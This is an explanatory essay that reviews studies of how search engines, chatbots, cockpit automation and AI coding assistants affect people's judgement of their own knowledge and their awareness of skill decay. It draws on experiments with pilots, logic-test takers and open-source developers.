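In *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions* (2015), Ferguson, McLean and Risko report a result that seems to point the other way. They asked people general-knowledge questions, such as what the capital of France is. Participants first said whether they knew the answer, and those who said they did then gave it. When participants said they didn't know, one group had to look the answer up and the other moved on to the next question. The group that could look things up was less willing to say they knew.

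In this experiment, people with internet access had to do extra work when they admitted not knowing an answer. Laziness would have led them to claim to know more, so it can't explain the result. Risko suggests that finding the right answer is rewarding, which may make people less inclined to offer a doubtful answer of their own. The people with internet access may also have applied a stricter standard for "knowing" because a reliable answer was close at hand.

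The result is compatible with Ward's. Ferguson and colleagues asked people whether they knew a particular answer before they looked anything up, while Fisher and Ward asked about people's general abilities after they had searched. A doctor might check a half-remembered drug dose because the reference is open on the screen, and still end the day with a high opinion of their own knowledge. Checking the dose makes the doctor's work safer but gives them less practice at remembering doses.

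Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the rise in confidence in four experiments and looked for its cause. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Pictures on the web pages did not cause the difference. In the last experiment, instead of searching, some people saw a list of results with a short preview of each page before they read the explanations, and they became as confident as those who had searched. The previews apparently made the material seem familiar when people read it in full, much as the numbers in Reder and Ritter's problems made those problems seem familiar.

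A simpler explanation is that searching provides the ordinary cues people use to judge what they know, so there is less need to suppose that they confuse the internet with their own minds. *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a dissertation with nine experiments on explanations, translations and word-search puzzles, similarly argues that the effect of searching on people's judgements depends on the cues available while they search. If so, the size of the effect should vary between tools, and designers could reduce it by changing what users see and when.

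Some related findings are less secure. A well-known 2011 paper by Sparrow and colleagues reported that hard questions make people think of computers, and Risko cites it as background to the 2015 experiment. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, a replication, could not clearly confirm this. The result concerns which words come to mind, not how people rate themselves, so it does not directly undermine Fisher's and Ward's findings.

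### Chatbots instead of search engines

Experiments so far have produced conflicting results on whether chatbots raise users' confidence more than search engines do. A larger effect would be plausible because a chatbot gives a finished explanation, so its users do even less of the work than people who search.

The clearest evidence that they do comes from *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint about the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works better than they do. 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote their explanations and rated them. Some students had first asked a custom version of ChatGPT for explanations, some had received the same texts directly, and some had received nothing. The gap between the first prediction and the later self-rating was largest among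 those who had used ChatGPT. They also wrote less accurate explanations than the students who had received the same texts directly. The later ratings suggest that students can notice they have overestimated their understanding once they have to explain something themselves.

Hamilton, Ward and Yao (2025), in *Mind or Machine?*, found nearly the opposite with conversational digital agents. In their first experiment, unlike search-engine users, people who got information from an agent did not rate their own cognitive abilities higher. In their second, people who used an agent with human-like features may even have rated themselves lower than people who thought alone. The researchers suggest that a conversation makes it clearer that the knowledge belongs to someone or something else. This fits Ward's observation that people who ask a friend know where the answer came from. The effect may not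 hold for an AI tool inside other software, such as one that marks a scan or completes a line of code, because the user doesn't converse with it.

Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* describes seven experiments in which researchers randomly assigned more than 10,000 people to research topics such as growing vegetables with either ChatGPT or Google. ChatGPT users then wrote shorter, more generic advice for a friend than Google users did, and said they had learned less. According to PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, the ChatGPT users' knowledge was shallower even when both groups had seen identical facts.

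So the ChatGPT users' judgements went in the right direction. This is some of the best evidence that people can notice a downside of using AI, although it concerns learning something new rather than losing an old skill. It does not show that they could tell how much less they had learned. The comparison group had used Google, which itself seems to raise confidence, and people who feel they have learned less than usual can still overestimate what they have learned.

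How people use a chatbot also affects how accurately they judge their own understanding. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, interviewed 16 students about what they needed, then built a system with three ways of working with a language model. Students' perceived understanding came closest to their actual understanding in the mode based on "future-self explanations", which also demanded more effort. But they learned most in a different mode, which gave them guided hints, so a tool that teaches people well does not always give them the most accurate view of how much they have learned.

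### Watching someone else do it

The search experiments mostly concern facts and explanations, while much of what people hand over to AI is skilled work. *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) is closer to that. Its six experiments, with 2,225 people, tested whether watching a skilled performance makes people think they could do it themselves.

In the first experiment, 1,003 people imagined having one attempt at pulling a tablecloth from under a set of dishes. Those who had watched a video of the trick 20 times rated their chance of success at 3.91 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.12 for those who had watched it once, a gap of half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). Giving people more time with written instructions, or more time to think, did not clearly change their ratings.

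Three further experiments compared people's predictions with actual performance. In the darts experiment, one group predicted and another threw. In the other two, the same people made predictions and then attempted the task, which was either the moonwalk or a computer game in which players trace a maze with reversed controls.

| Task | Predicted, 1 viewing | Predicted, 20 viewings | Actual, 1 viewing | Actual, 20 viewings |
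|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dart (0–100 points) | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Moonwalk (rated 1–10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing game (0–100%) | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

Watching more often raised people's predictions of their own performance by 0.39 standard deviations for darts, 0.57 for the game and 0.66 for the moonwalk. Actual performance did not differ by more than chance could explain in any of the three. In the game, people overestimated their score by about 8 points after watching once and by about 19 after watching 20 times.

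Many of them realized after a single attempt that they had been wrong. After trying the moonwalk, 58% of those who had watched 20 times said they had done worse than they predicted, compared with 32% of those who had watched once. Handling the equipment can also help, even without an attempt. In the last experiment, people watched a juggler 20 times and then held the bowling pins for a minute without juggling them. Their rating of how much they had learned fell from 3.06 to 2.23 out of 7. The rating hardly changed among people who wrote an explanation of how to juggle or read the pins' weight and dimensions.

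Kardas and O'Brien's explanation is that viewers can follow the steps but do not find out what performing them feels like. When they cropped the tablecloth video to hide the performer's movements, watching it 20 times no longer made people feel they had learned much more, although they saw the trick succeed just as often.

This suggests that seeing how an AI tool gets its result could affect users' confidence in their own ability. A radiologist who sees only a mark on a suspicious area is like someone who sees the dishes stay on the table but not the hands that pull the cloth. A programmer who watches a coding tool work through a problem line by line sees the steps, and may be more likely to think "I could have done that". Explanations from AI tools could therefore make users overconfident, although most explanations are text, and reading more instructions did not raise confidence in the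 tablecloth experiment. Nobody has tested whether watching an AI system work has the same effect as watching a person.

The people in these experiments were also beginners, and nobody in any of the search, chatbot or watching experiments lost an established skill. Most used a tool or watched a video for a few minutes. Even *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) followed people for only eight days as they used ChatGPT or Google for informal learning in daily life. The experiments show that tools can change people's view of their own ability when the ability itself hasn't changed. They did not test the awareness gap that Macnamara and colleagues fear, in which people's ability falls but their view of it stays much the same.

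An experienced radiologist also has years of practice at the task, which Kardas and O'Brien's viewers lacked. Remembering how hard it is to find a small nodule on an unmarked scan might keep the radiologist realistic about their ability, but if the skill has since faded, the memory of having been good at it could make them overconfident.

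## Disused skills in the laboratory and in the cockpit

To find out whether people notice a real loss of skill, which the search and chatbot experiments did not involve, researchers can simply teach people something new and then have them stop practising. In *When AI Takes Over*, the surgeon Dinerstein (2025) describes five experiments from the paper *(Inaccurate) Beliefs about Skill Decay*, most of which worked this way. None of the participants had handed the task to an AI.

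### Predicting how much of a skill has faded

In the first three experiments, people recruited online learned to translate Latin, to predict the output of computer code, or to trace a line on a screen with a mouse whose directions were reversed. After a break of one, two or three weeks they did the task again, having first predicted how well they would do. They expected to get worse but underestimated by how much, foreseeing on average 47% of the loss in Latin, 41% in code reading and 72% in tracing.

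These percentages can be used to calculate the awareness gap, which is the actual loss multiplied by the share of it that the person did not foresee. If someone's Latin score falls from 80 to 60 and they foresaw 47% of that loss, they expected to lose 9.4 points, and the awareness gap is 10.6 points. The table applies the same invented loss of 20 points to all three tasks.

| Task | Share of the loss foreseen | Believed loss | Awareness gap |
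|---|---|---|---|
| Latin translation | 47% | 9.4 points | 10.6 points |
| Code reading | 41% | 8.2 points | 11.8 points |
| Mirror tracing | 72% | 14.4 points | 5.6 points |

People judged their own skill most accurately on the physical task, but three tasks are too few to show that people generally track physical skills better than mental ones. If they do, surgeons would be more likely than radiologists to notice their own loss of skill.

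Strictly, the awareness gap concerns a loss that has already happened, so the timing of people's predictions matters. Someone who has just learned a task has to forecast how much they will forget, while someone who returns two weeks later can judge how much they still remember. In the fourth experiment people made both predictions, and the later one was 42% more accurate but still missed 36% of the loss. If "42% more accurate" means that the error shrank by 42%, the earlier prediction had missed about 62%. For a 20-point loss, the gap would have been about 12 points right after learning and about 7 just before the retest.

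This improvement resembles the one Fraundorf and colleagues reported for memory predictions made after a delay. People who always have the AI running do not get that delay.

The length of the break, gender and initial skill made no reliable difference to how wrong people were, but age did. Older participants lost more of the skill over two weeks and were less aware of the loss, apparently because they did not adjust their expectations to their faster decline.

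### Why people underestimate the loss

The researchers tested three explanations in the fifth experiment. The first is projection bias, in which people who feel competent now may be unable to imagine feeling less competent later. The second is ego bias, the wish to think well of oneself. The third is that people may misunderstand how skills fade.

To separate these explanations, the researchers asked a new group to predict how much other people's skills would decline, and told them whether each performer had received no training, a little or a lot. Errors did not grow with training, as they should have if projection bias were the cause, since better-trained people feel more competent. The outsiders were much more accurate than the performers, which fits ego bias because they were not judging their own skills. But they also underestimated the decline, so wrong ideas about skill decay seem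 to play a part as well.

The case for ego bias is weaker than the case for wrong ideas, because performers also differ from outsiders in remembering the task. Using machine learning, the researchers found that people's average score, best score and age were the strongest predictors of how they would do after the break. When predicting this themselves, performers relied heavily on their best score and practically ignored their age. Outsiders relied somewhat less on the best score but also gave age too little weight. Performers might start from their best round because it flatters them, or only because they remember it most clearly.

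People with a realistic idea of forgetting can still make a large error if they start from their best round. Suppose a person scored 60, 65 and 85 in three rounds of Latin, an average of 70, and correctly believes that a two-week break lowers scores by 10 points. If they subtract the 10 points from their best score, they will predict 75, above their old average. An investigator who compares the prediction with that average will conclude that the person expected to improve. To tell a mistake about forgetting from a mistake about the starting level, the investigator would also have to ask people how good they think they were before the break.

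When people work with AI, the best result they remember may be one that the AI helped produce. A radiologist who recalls missing almost nothing one month would then start any estimate of their own skill from a score they had not achieved unaided.

Wrong ideas about skill decay fit a wider pattern that psychologists call stability bias, the tendency to assume that memory will stay about the same. In one series of 12 experiments, people who expected to study a list of word pairs up to four times predicted little or no benefit from the extra rounds, but they learned a great deal from them. When the researchers asked directly, the same people said that studying leads to learning.

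Horn and Loewenstein report a similar error in *Underestimating Learning by Doing*. People expected to improve less with practice than they did on tasks that included mirror tracing and Latin translation. This seems at odds with Dinerstein's claim that people overestimate how easily they can recover a lost skill. None of the five experiments tested that claim, but if people also underestimate how fast they relearn, they may underestimate both how much skill they lose and how easily they can regain it.

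The participants had learned their skills recently and went without using them for three weeks at most. Experienced professionals have practised for years, which should slow the decline, but they may also go years without unaided practice. There is less evidence on such long gaps. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports on skills with a physical component, notes that earlier reviews linked longer disuse to greater decay but drew on a modest number of studies, most with short gaps.

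The participants also knew that they had stopped. Macnamara and colleagues hypothesize that people who keep working with a tool lack this warning. If people miss about half of a loss when they know exactly how long they have been away, those without an obvious break might miss more. The best-studied group of this kind is airline pilots, who still fly regularly but leave much of the flying to automation.

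### What pilots keep and what they lose

Modern airliners automate the physical and mental parts of flying. An autopilot moves the controls, an autothrottle sets the engine power, and a flight director shows a pilot flying by hand which control movements to make. A flight management computer follows a route the pilots enter before departure. Another system monitors the instruments and alerts the crew when one fails.

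In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well if they had learned these skills thoroughly. But they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising that something was wrong.

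Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked whether pilots who keep flying with automation lose their skills as pilots who stop flying do. Pilots who keep flying can maintain their skills by switching the automation off from time to time and by checking its work as it goes, for instance by comparing a new course with the chart. Active checking might preserve their mental skills, but pilots who "set it and forget it" might lose those skills much as the pilots who stopped flying did.

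The researchers recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, 7 captains and 9 first officers, with an average of 17,844 flying hours. Each spent about five hours in a full-motion simulator at a NASA research centre, flying into Memphis, an airport new to most of them. A second pilot, working with the researchers, did routine tasks on request but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

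To test the physical skills, Casner and colleagues had the pilots fly with the autopilot on, then by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, then by hand without the flight director. They counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or went far enough off course to push the course indicator to the end of its scale. The results for the arrival, the part of the flight before the final approach, were as follows.

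| Assignments missed during the arrival | Autopilot on | By hand, with flight director | By hand, without flight director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

These differences could be due to chance, and the pilots made few errors on the final approach. They had more trouble after breaking off a landing, when a lot happens quickly. With the flight director and autothrottle they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments, but without the flight director they missed 2. Lost handling skill cannot easily explain why pilots did better with less help. Because the arrival showed a similar pattern, Casner and colleagues suspected that the autothrottle works less well without the autopilot or that pilots don't fully understand it in that setting.

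Casner and colleagues concluded that the physical skills were mostly intact, even though only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

The mental skills were in worse condition. The researchers switched off the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate with older radio beacons, which require the pilot to track the aircraft's progress and reset the equipment at each point on the route. All 16 had trained on these beacons, but none still practised with them. Nearly all could tune in a beacon and fly to it, but the pilots missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of 4,686 feet, compared with less than 1,000 feet for altitudes missed in the tests of physical skill.

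Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns of failed instruments. They introduced errors into the pilot's own heading indicator and altimeter, which the pilot could discover by checking the other instruments. They then made every airspeed reading wrong at once. The pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with recognising these failures and with navigation than with handling the aircraft. This part of the study most resembles the situation of a radiologist whose AI fails to mark a tumour, because the pilots had to notice a fault without the alert they were used to.

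About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director and 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots' performance on the mental tasks, but not their handling of the controls, was associated with how often their minds wandered while the automation was on. Active checking may therefore protect mental skills, or pilots who navigate well may find the automation's work more interesting to follow.

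The study had no earlier scores for these pilots, so it could not measure how much skill each had lost. The pilots were asked how often they practised but not how good they thought they still were. Their answers show they knew they had stopped navigating by radio beacon. Unlike a radiologist who reads every scan with AI, they had an obvious sign of disuse, because the old and new equipment are separate devices.

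Other studies found that the physical skills eroded more. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that pilots' manual flying depended on how much they had flown by hand recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots make an approach by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did.

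Different scoring methods may explain much of the disagreement with Casner and colleagues, who counted only errors large enough to matter in operation. A pilot who used to stay within 2 knots of the assigned speed and now strays by 8 has become less precise but would have made no errors by their count. Long experience also seems to be a poor guide to current skill, yet senior pilots and radiologists are likely to base their confidence on it.

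### Pilots' opinions of their own flying

Very few studies have compared pilots' opinions of their manual flying with graded flights; most have only collected the opinions. In a 1998 survey by Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, 43% of pilots said their manual skills had declined since they began flying highly automated aircraft. This shows that many pilots suspect a loss, but not whether they are the ones whose skills have declined.

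Michael Gillen, an airline captain, compared pilots' opinions of their own flying with an examiner's grades. AeroSafety World's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010) reports that 30 US airline pilots answered a survey about their instrument flying and then flew five manoeuvres in a simulator without automation. The examiner graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5. A 4 met the standard for an airline transport pilot certificate, the highest US pilot qualification. A 3 meant minor deviations that the pilot promptly corrected, and a 2 meant major deviations lasting more than ten seconds.

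| Manoeuvre | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Takeoff | 3.2 |
| Missed approach (breaking off a landing) | 3.1 |
| Engine failure during takeoff | 3.0 |
| Approach using a radio guidance beam | 3.0 |
| Holding (circling in a set pattern) | 2.4 |

Every average was significantly below 4. Airline captains must meet the certificate standard to qualify, so the low grades suggest a decline, though nobody had graded the same pilots on these manoeuvres before. Part of the shortfall may be because the pilots flew without a briefing, while certificate candidates know what is coming and can prepare.

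In the survey, 79% of the pilots agreed, strongly or somewhat, that their basic instrument skills had declined over time, and most of them were probably right. Yet all 30 also agreed that they could fly a takeoff with an engine failure, a guided approach and a missed approach without automation. Their survey answers did not correlate with their grades. The article concludes that they had a false sense of confidence.

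The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The pilots agreed only that they could fly the manoeuvres, without reference to the certificate standard, so a pilot who earned a 3 by flying the manoeuvre and correcting their own mistakes could accurately agree. The statement also left out holding, where the grades were worst. And because every pilot agreed either strongly or somewhat, the answers differed so little that 30 pilots may be too few to reveal a correlation with anything.

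The pilots seem to have known roughly that skills had declined, but their answers did not correlate with how well they flew. If this result is right, an airline manager could not use the answers to work out which pilots need more training. The study cannot provide an awareness gap, because it has no earlier grades and because "somewhat agree" cannot be converted into the number of points a pilot thinks they have lost.

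Pilots may also have counted too much as practice. In Gillen's survey, 79% said they often practised basic instrument skills, and 80% strongly agreed that they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but Gillen did not ask whether they kept the flight director on. Casner and colleagues, who did make that distinction, found that 11 of their 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only 2 ever turned both off. A pilot who follows the flight director practises moving the controls but not deciding how to move them. Someone who writes their own code but lets an AI choose the approach could make the same mistake and sincerely report practising every day.

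Gillen's study did not reproduce the difference between long-haul and short-haul pilots. Its 12 wide-body pilots, who make few landings, earned about the same grades as its 18 narrow-body pilots, who land often. The wide-body pilots had more experience of older aircraft, which may have compensated for their lack of recent practice. The groups were also much smaller than Haslbeck and Hoermann's, so the study could have missed a real difference.

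### Checks that do not depend on pilots noticing

Aviation authorities limit how long pilots can go without practice, even if the pilots feel perfectly capable. In the United States, a private pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but a pilot who wants to fly on instruments must have practised within the past six months. Casner and colleagues trace this difference to early research on forgetting, which showed that mental skills need more frequent practice.

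Such limits are less useful for airline pilots, who fly often. A pilot can meet a requirement for recent flying with the automation on, much as a radiologist can read thousands of scans a year, always with AI assistance. Airlines therefore also test their pilots in simulators, where an examiner decides whether they pass. Under the standard US rules, a captain takes a proficiency check at least once a year, though the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets airlines run alternative programmes with different intervals.

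The FAA's early concern about automation was partly separate from the loss of manual skills. After an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya in 1994 and killed 264 people, the agency set up a team to study how crews work with automated systems. The team found that pilots often misunderstood the automation and when to use it, a problem that even a pilot with perfect manual skills can have. But investigators in several countries have also cited poor manual flying in accidents, as the Flight Safety Foundation notes.

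In 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have their pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. It added recommendations on training and company policy in 2017, and broader guidance on manual flying, the use of automation and flight path monitoring in 2022. Airlines can choose not to follow this advice, and if they only permit manual flying, pilots who feel no need for practice may not do it.

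The training rules are stricter. Since 2019, section 121.423 of the federal aviation regulations has required airline pilots to practise certain manual tasks in a simulator and to repeat most of them at least every two years. These tasks include flying slowly by hand, hand-flying an instrument departure and arrival, and keeping control when the airspeed readings are unreliable. The last task resembles the failure that Casner and colleagues created by making every airspeed reading wrong. It exercises the pilot's ability to recognise and reason about a fault as well as to handle the controls.

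How an airline runs a check affects what it can learn about lost skill. Gillen used "first look" results, which airlines collect by having a pilot fly a manoeuvre without a briefing at the start of a training session. These results are closer to how the pilot would perform in a real failure than results from a rehearsed test. Airport security uses a related method when it shows screeners test images among those of real bags.

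A pass also reveals little about decline. If a pilot's grade falls from 5 to 4 over six years, the pilot still passes every check, and an airline that records only passes will see no change. If the airline kept the grades and showed them to the pilot, both would know about the loss before it became dangerous. The airline could also ask pilots to predict their grade before each first look. With little extra work, it would then have the series of unaided scores and self-assessments that Gillen's study lacked.

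## Logic problems and software tasks done with AI

An airline that grades pilots with the automation off measures their unaided skill. Research on chatbots and coding assistants has more often asked people to judge work they have just done with AI. People can misjudge this assisted work even when they judge their unaided skill correctly. A law student might think they solved 17 of 20 problems with ChatGPT when they solved 13, yet know they would solve only 9 alone. Such errors don't show that anyone has failed to notice a loss of skill. They are still relevant because people who work with AI every day would have to notice a loss mostly from assisted work.

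### Scores on a law-school test

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. ChatGPT appeared beside each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering. Before and after the test, they estimated how many problems they would solve with ChatGPT and without it, and how many it would solve by itself. The researchers also ran ChatGPT (GPT-4o) through the test 100 times on its own.

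| Problems solved out of 20 | Estimate before the test | Estimate after the test | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant with ChatGPT | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| Participant alone | 11.64 | 11.61 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |

People overestimated their score with ChatGPT by about three and a half points and ChatGPT's own score by about four. (A few people seem to have entered impossible scores above 20 for ChatGPT, but the average estimate was also about 18 in the parts of the sample without such entries.) They thought, correctly, that ChatGPT would have done slightly better without them. So they may have copied ChatGPT's answers and assumed that nearly all were right, rather than thinking too highly of their own reasoning.

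Their descriptions of how they worked fit this explanation. The researchers classed 145 of the 246 as relying heavily on ChatGPT, typically by pasting in the problem and accepting the answer. In *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Aalto University's announcement of the study's publication in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2025, the researcher Robin Welsch suggests that people might judge themselves better if they had to send several prompts. The study gives little reason to expect this, because people who treated ChatGPT as a partner, or used it only to check their own answers, were not noticeably better at judging their scores.

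If the error in people's estimates comes mostly from misjudging ChatGPT, it also depends on which version they used. If the model had solved 17 of the 20 problems, people who copied its answers and estimated a score of 17 would have been right without having any more insight into their own work.

To find out whether AI causes overestimation, researchers need a comparison group that works without it. In their first study, Fernandes and colleagues took this group from earlier research by Jansen and colleagues, in which 3,543 people had taken the same test unaided and scored 9.45 on average. In their second study, Fernandes and colleagues recruited 500 new people, split them between working with ChatGPT and working alone, and analysed the results of 452. They also promised a small payment for an accurate self-estimate, in case people in the first study had not tried to judge themselves carefully.

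The ChatGPT users scored 13.31 but estimated 17.13, overestimating by 3.8 points. The people working alone scored 9.71 but estimated 13.62, overestimating by 3.9 points. (Other figures in the preprint imply that the people working alone scored about 9.5, which would make their error slightly larger.) ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates by about the same amount, so the error stayed about the same.

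Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, correctly reports that the payment did not correct the overestimation. Dolan also describes AI as distorting people's ability to assess their performance, but the second study does not show that AI caused the error, because people working alone overestimated just as much. Similarly, people's confidence in individual answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally poorly whether or not they used AI.

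But uneven exclusions weaken the comparison. The researchers kept 245 of the 250 people who used ChatGPT but only 207 of the 250 who worked alone, mainly because they excluded people who finished too quickly. If those people were guessing, removing them made the unaided group look more careful than it was.

People sometimes underestimate how well they will do. In the fractions experiment by Maier and colleagues, people solved slightly more test problems than they had predicted, whether or not they had practised with AI.

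Fernandes and colleagues found that people who rated their technical understanding of AI higher tended to overestimate their scores on AI-assisted work more. The correlation was weak, at 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second, so differences in self-rated understanding account for only about 4% of the variation in the error. People who are generous about their knowledge of AI may be equally generous about their test scores, so the result doesn't show that learning about AI makes anyone overconfident. But it suggests that employers shouldn't assume that staff who call themselves AI experts are good judges of their own AI-assisted work.

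### What ChatGPT users thought they could do alone

The participants' estimates of their unaided scores are more relevant to deskilling. The ChatGPT users in the first study thought they would have solved about 11.6 problems alone, roughly two more than the 9.45 that Jansen's participants solved. Because these were different groups, the gap may not mean that the ChatGPT users overrated themselves by two points.

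The two figures come from different people, so comparing them cannot settle this. The ChatGPT users may have been better at logic than Jansen's participants, in which case 11.6 could have been accurate. That is less likely given the unaided group in the second study, which Fernandes and colleagues recruited through the same website as the ChatGPT users and which also averaged below 10. But a group average doesn't show how well each person judged their own ability. If one person would have scored 16 alone and another 6, and both estimated 11, their average estimate would be right even though each of them was wrong by five points.

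Researchers could settle the question by having the same people solve half the problems with ChatGPT and an equally difficult half alone, then estimate their score on each half. Even this would measure only how accurately people judge their current skill, not whether they have noticed a decline.

Reassuringly, solving 20 problems with ChatGPT did not lead people to think they could have solved more by themselves. Their average estimate of their unaided score was almost the same after the test as before it. This fits Hamilton and colleagues' finding that people who got information from a conversational agent did not rate their own abilities higher. The ChatGPT users' estimate was also two points lower than that of people in the second study who had just worked alone, so they were, if anything, more modest about their unaided ability.

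But the ChatGPT users' opinion of their own ability did not fall either. They got through hard problems without the kind of failure that may lower it. Over one session this does no harm, but over several years it could keep people from noticing that their skills have declined.

### The Dunning–Kruger effect

In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who do badly on a test tend to overestimate their score the most, while people who do very well often underestimate theirs. This is now called the Dunning-Kruger effect. They argued that people need the same skill to recognise a good answer as to produce one, so unskilled people can't see how badly they are doing. If they are right, people who lose a skill also lose some of their ability to notice that it has gone.

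Critics reply that the pattern is at least partly a statistical artefact called regression to the mean. Suppose everyone who takes a 20-question test is equally skilled and would average 10, but luck spreads their scores from 7 to 13. If they all estimate 12, the person who scored 7 has overestimated by five points and the person who scored 13 has underestimated by one. A graph of these results would show a Dunning–Kruger effect, though nobody has less insight than anyone else. A general tendency to guess high and a weak link between estimates and scores are enough to produce the pattern.

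Fernandes and colleagues tried to allow for luck with a statistical model. It assumes each person has an underlying skill, θ, and solves each problem with probability Φ(θ), where Φ is a standard curve that turns any number into a probability. The person's estimate of their score depends on Φ((θ + b)/σ). The bias b, when it is above 0, raises everyone's estimates. The noise σ, when it is above 1, pulls estimates towards the middle of the scale. The researchers say there is a Dunning–Kruger effect when b is above 0 and σ is above 1.

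For Jansen's unaided participants, b was 0.23 and σ was 1.78. For the ChatGPT users in the first study, b was 0.45 and σ was 1.01, which means there was almost no noise. With these values, the formula predicts the estimates that a weak and a strong performer would give.

| Expected score out of 20 | Estimate with the unaided group's values | Estimate with the ChatGPT users' values |
|---|---|---|
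| 6 | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| 16 | 14.5 | 18.0 |

The weak performer overestimates and the strong one underestimates with the unaided group's values, but both overestimate with the ChatGPT users' values. This is what Fernandes and colleagues mean when they write that the effect disappeared with AI. The second study gave a similar but less certain result. σ was 1.53 for people working alone and 1.13 for ChatGPT users (plausible range 0.93 to 1.36), so a smaller effect may have remained.

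In the first study, the ChatGPT users with the lowest scores misjudged their performance by much more than those with the highest scores, so Dolan is wrong to describe the overestimation as uniform. The groups below are unequal in size because many people had the same score.

| Group in the first study | People | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scorers | 110 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
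| Second group | 59 | 14 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| Third group | 55 | 15 | 17.4 | 2.4 |
| Highest scorers | 22 | 16 | 17.7 | 1.7 |

The model is compatible with this. Someone who scores 16 can overestimate their score by at most four points, so the same bias produces a smaller error for high scorers.

The change doesn't mean that AI helps weak reasoners see their weaknesses. More than half of the ChatGPT users scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher. The scores were close together because ChatGPT had supplied many of the answers. Someone who would have solved 6 problems alone and someone who would have solved 14 could both score 14 with its help. A test of assisted performance barely distinguishes between these two people, so it can hardly show that the first has less insight than the second. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled at the task but still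 unaware of how well they did.

The study also doesn't test Kruger and Dunning's explanation. The model gives everyone in a group the same σ, so it cannot show whether less skilled people have less insight. Since nobody measured the ChatGPT users' unaided skill, the weakest reasoners among them may have been the most mistaken about what they could do alone.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

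People in the logic study had no way to check their answers. Professional programmers know their work much better and find out whether their code runs. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how well such programmers judge whether AI saves them time.

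The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The projects were large and mature, with about 1.1 million lines of code each. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When they could use it, the developers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and the AI models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and recorded the time spent on each.

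The developers forecast that AI would cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%, and after the study they believed it had done so by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%.

The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and developers who knew their code extremely well. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that it might not apply to unfamiliar code or later models, and the tools have improved greatly since. The developers' misjudgement is of more lasting interest, because experience with the tools hardly corrected it. Outsiders did no better, with economists predicting a time saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

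The developers misjudged how AI affected the time their tasks took, but they knew fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated 0.64 with the actual times for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

That difference is hard for developers to notice themselves. A developer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long the same task would have taken without it. Even a developer who remembered every completion time perfectly could easily have missed a 19% slowdown when comparing averages, because each had completed only eight or nine tasks with AI and about seven without it, and some tasks took minutes while others took hours. Their answers after the study may have mostly reflected their initial expectations. Professionals have the same problem when they try to judge from a few unaided cases whether their skill has declined.

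The developers may also have judged their speed by how the work felt. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said working with AI took less effort. If an hour of reviewing feels shorter than an hour of writing code, they could easily have believed they were saving time.

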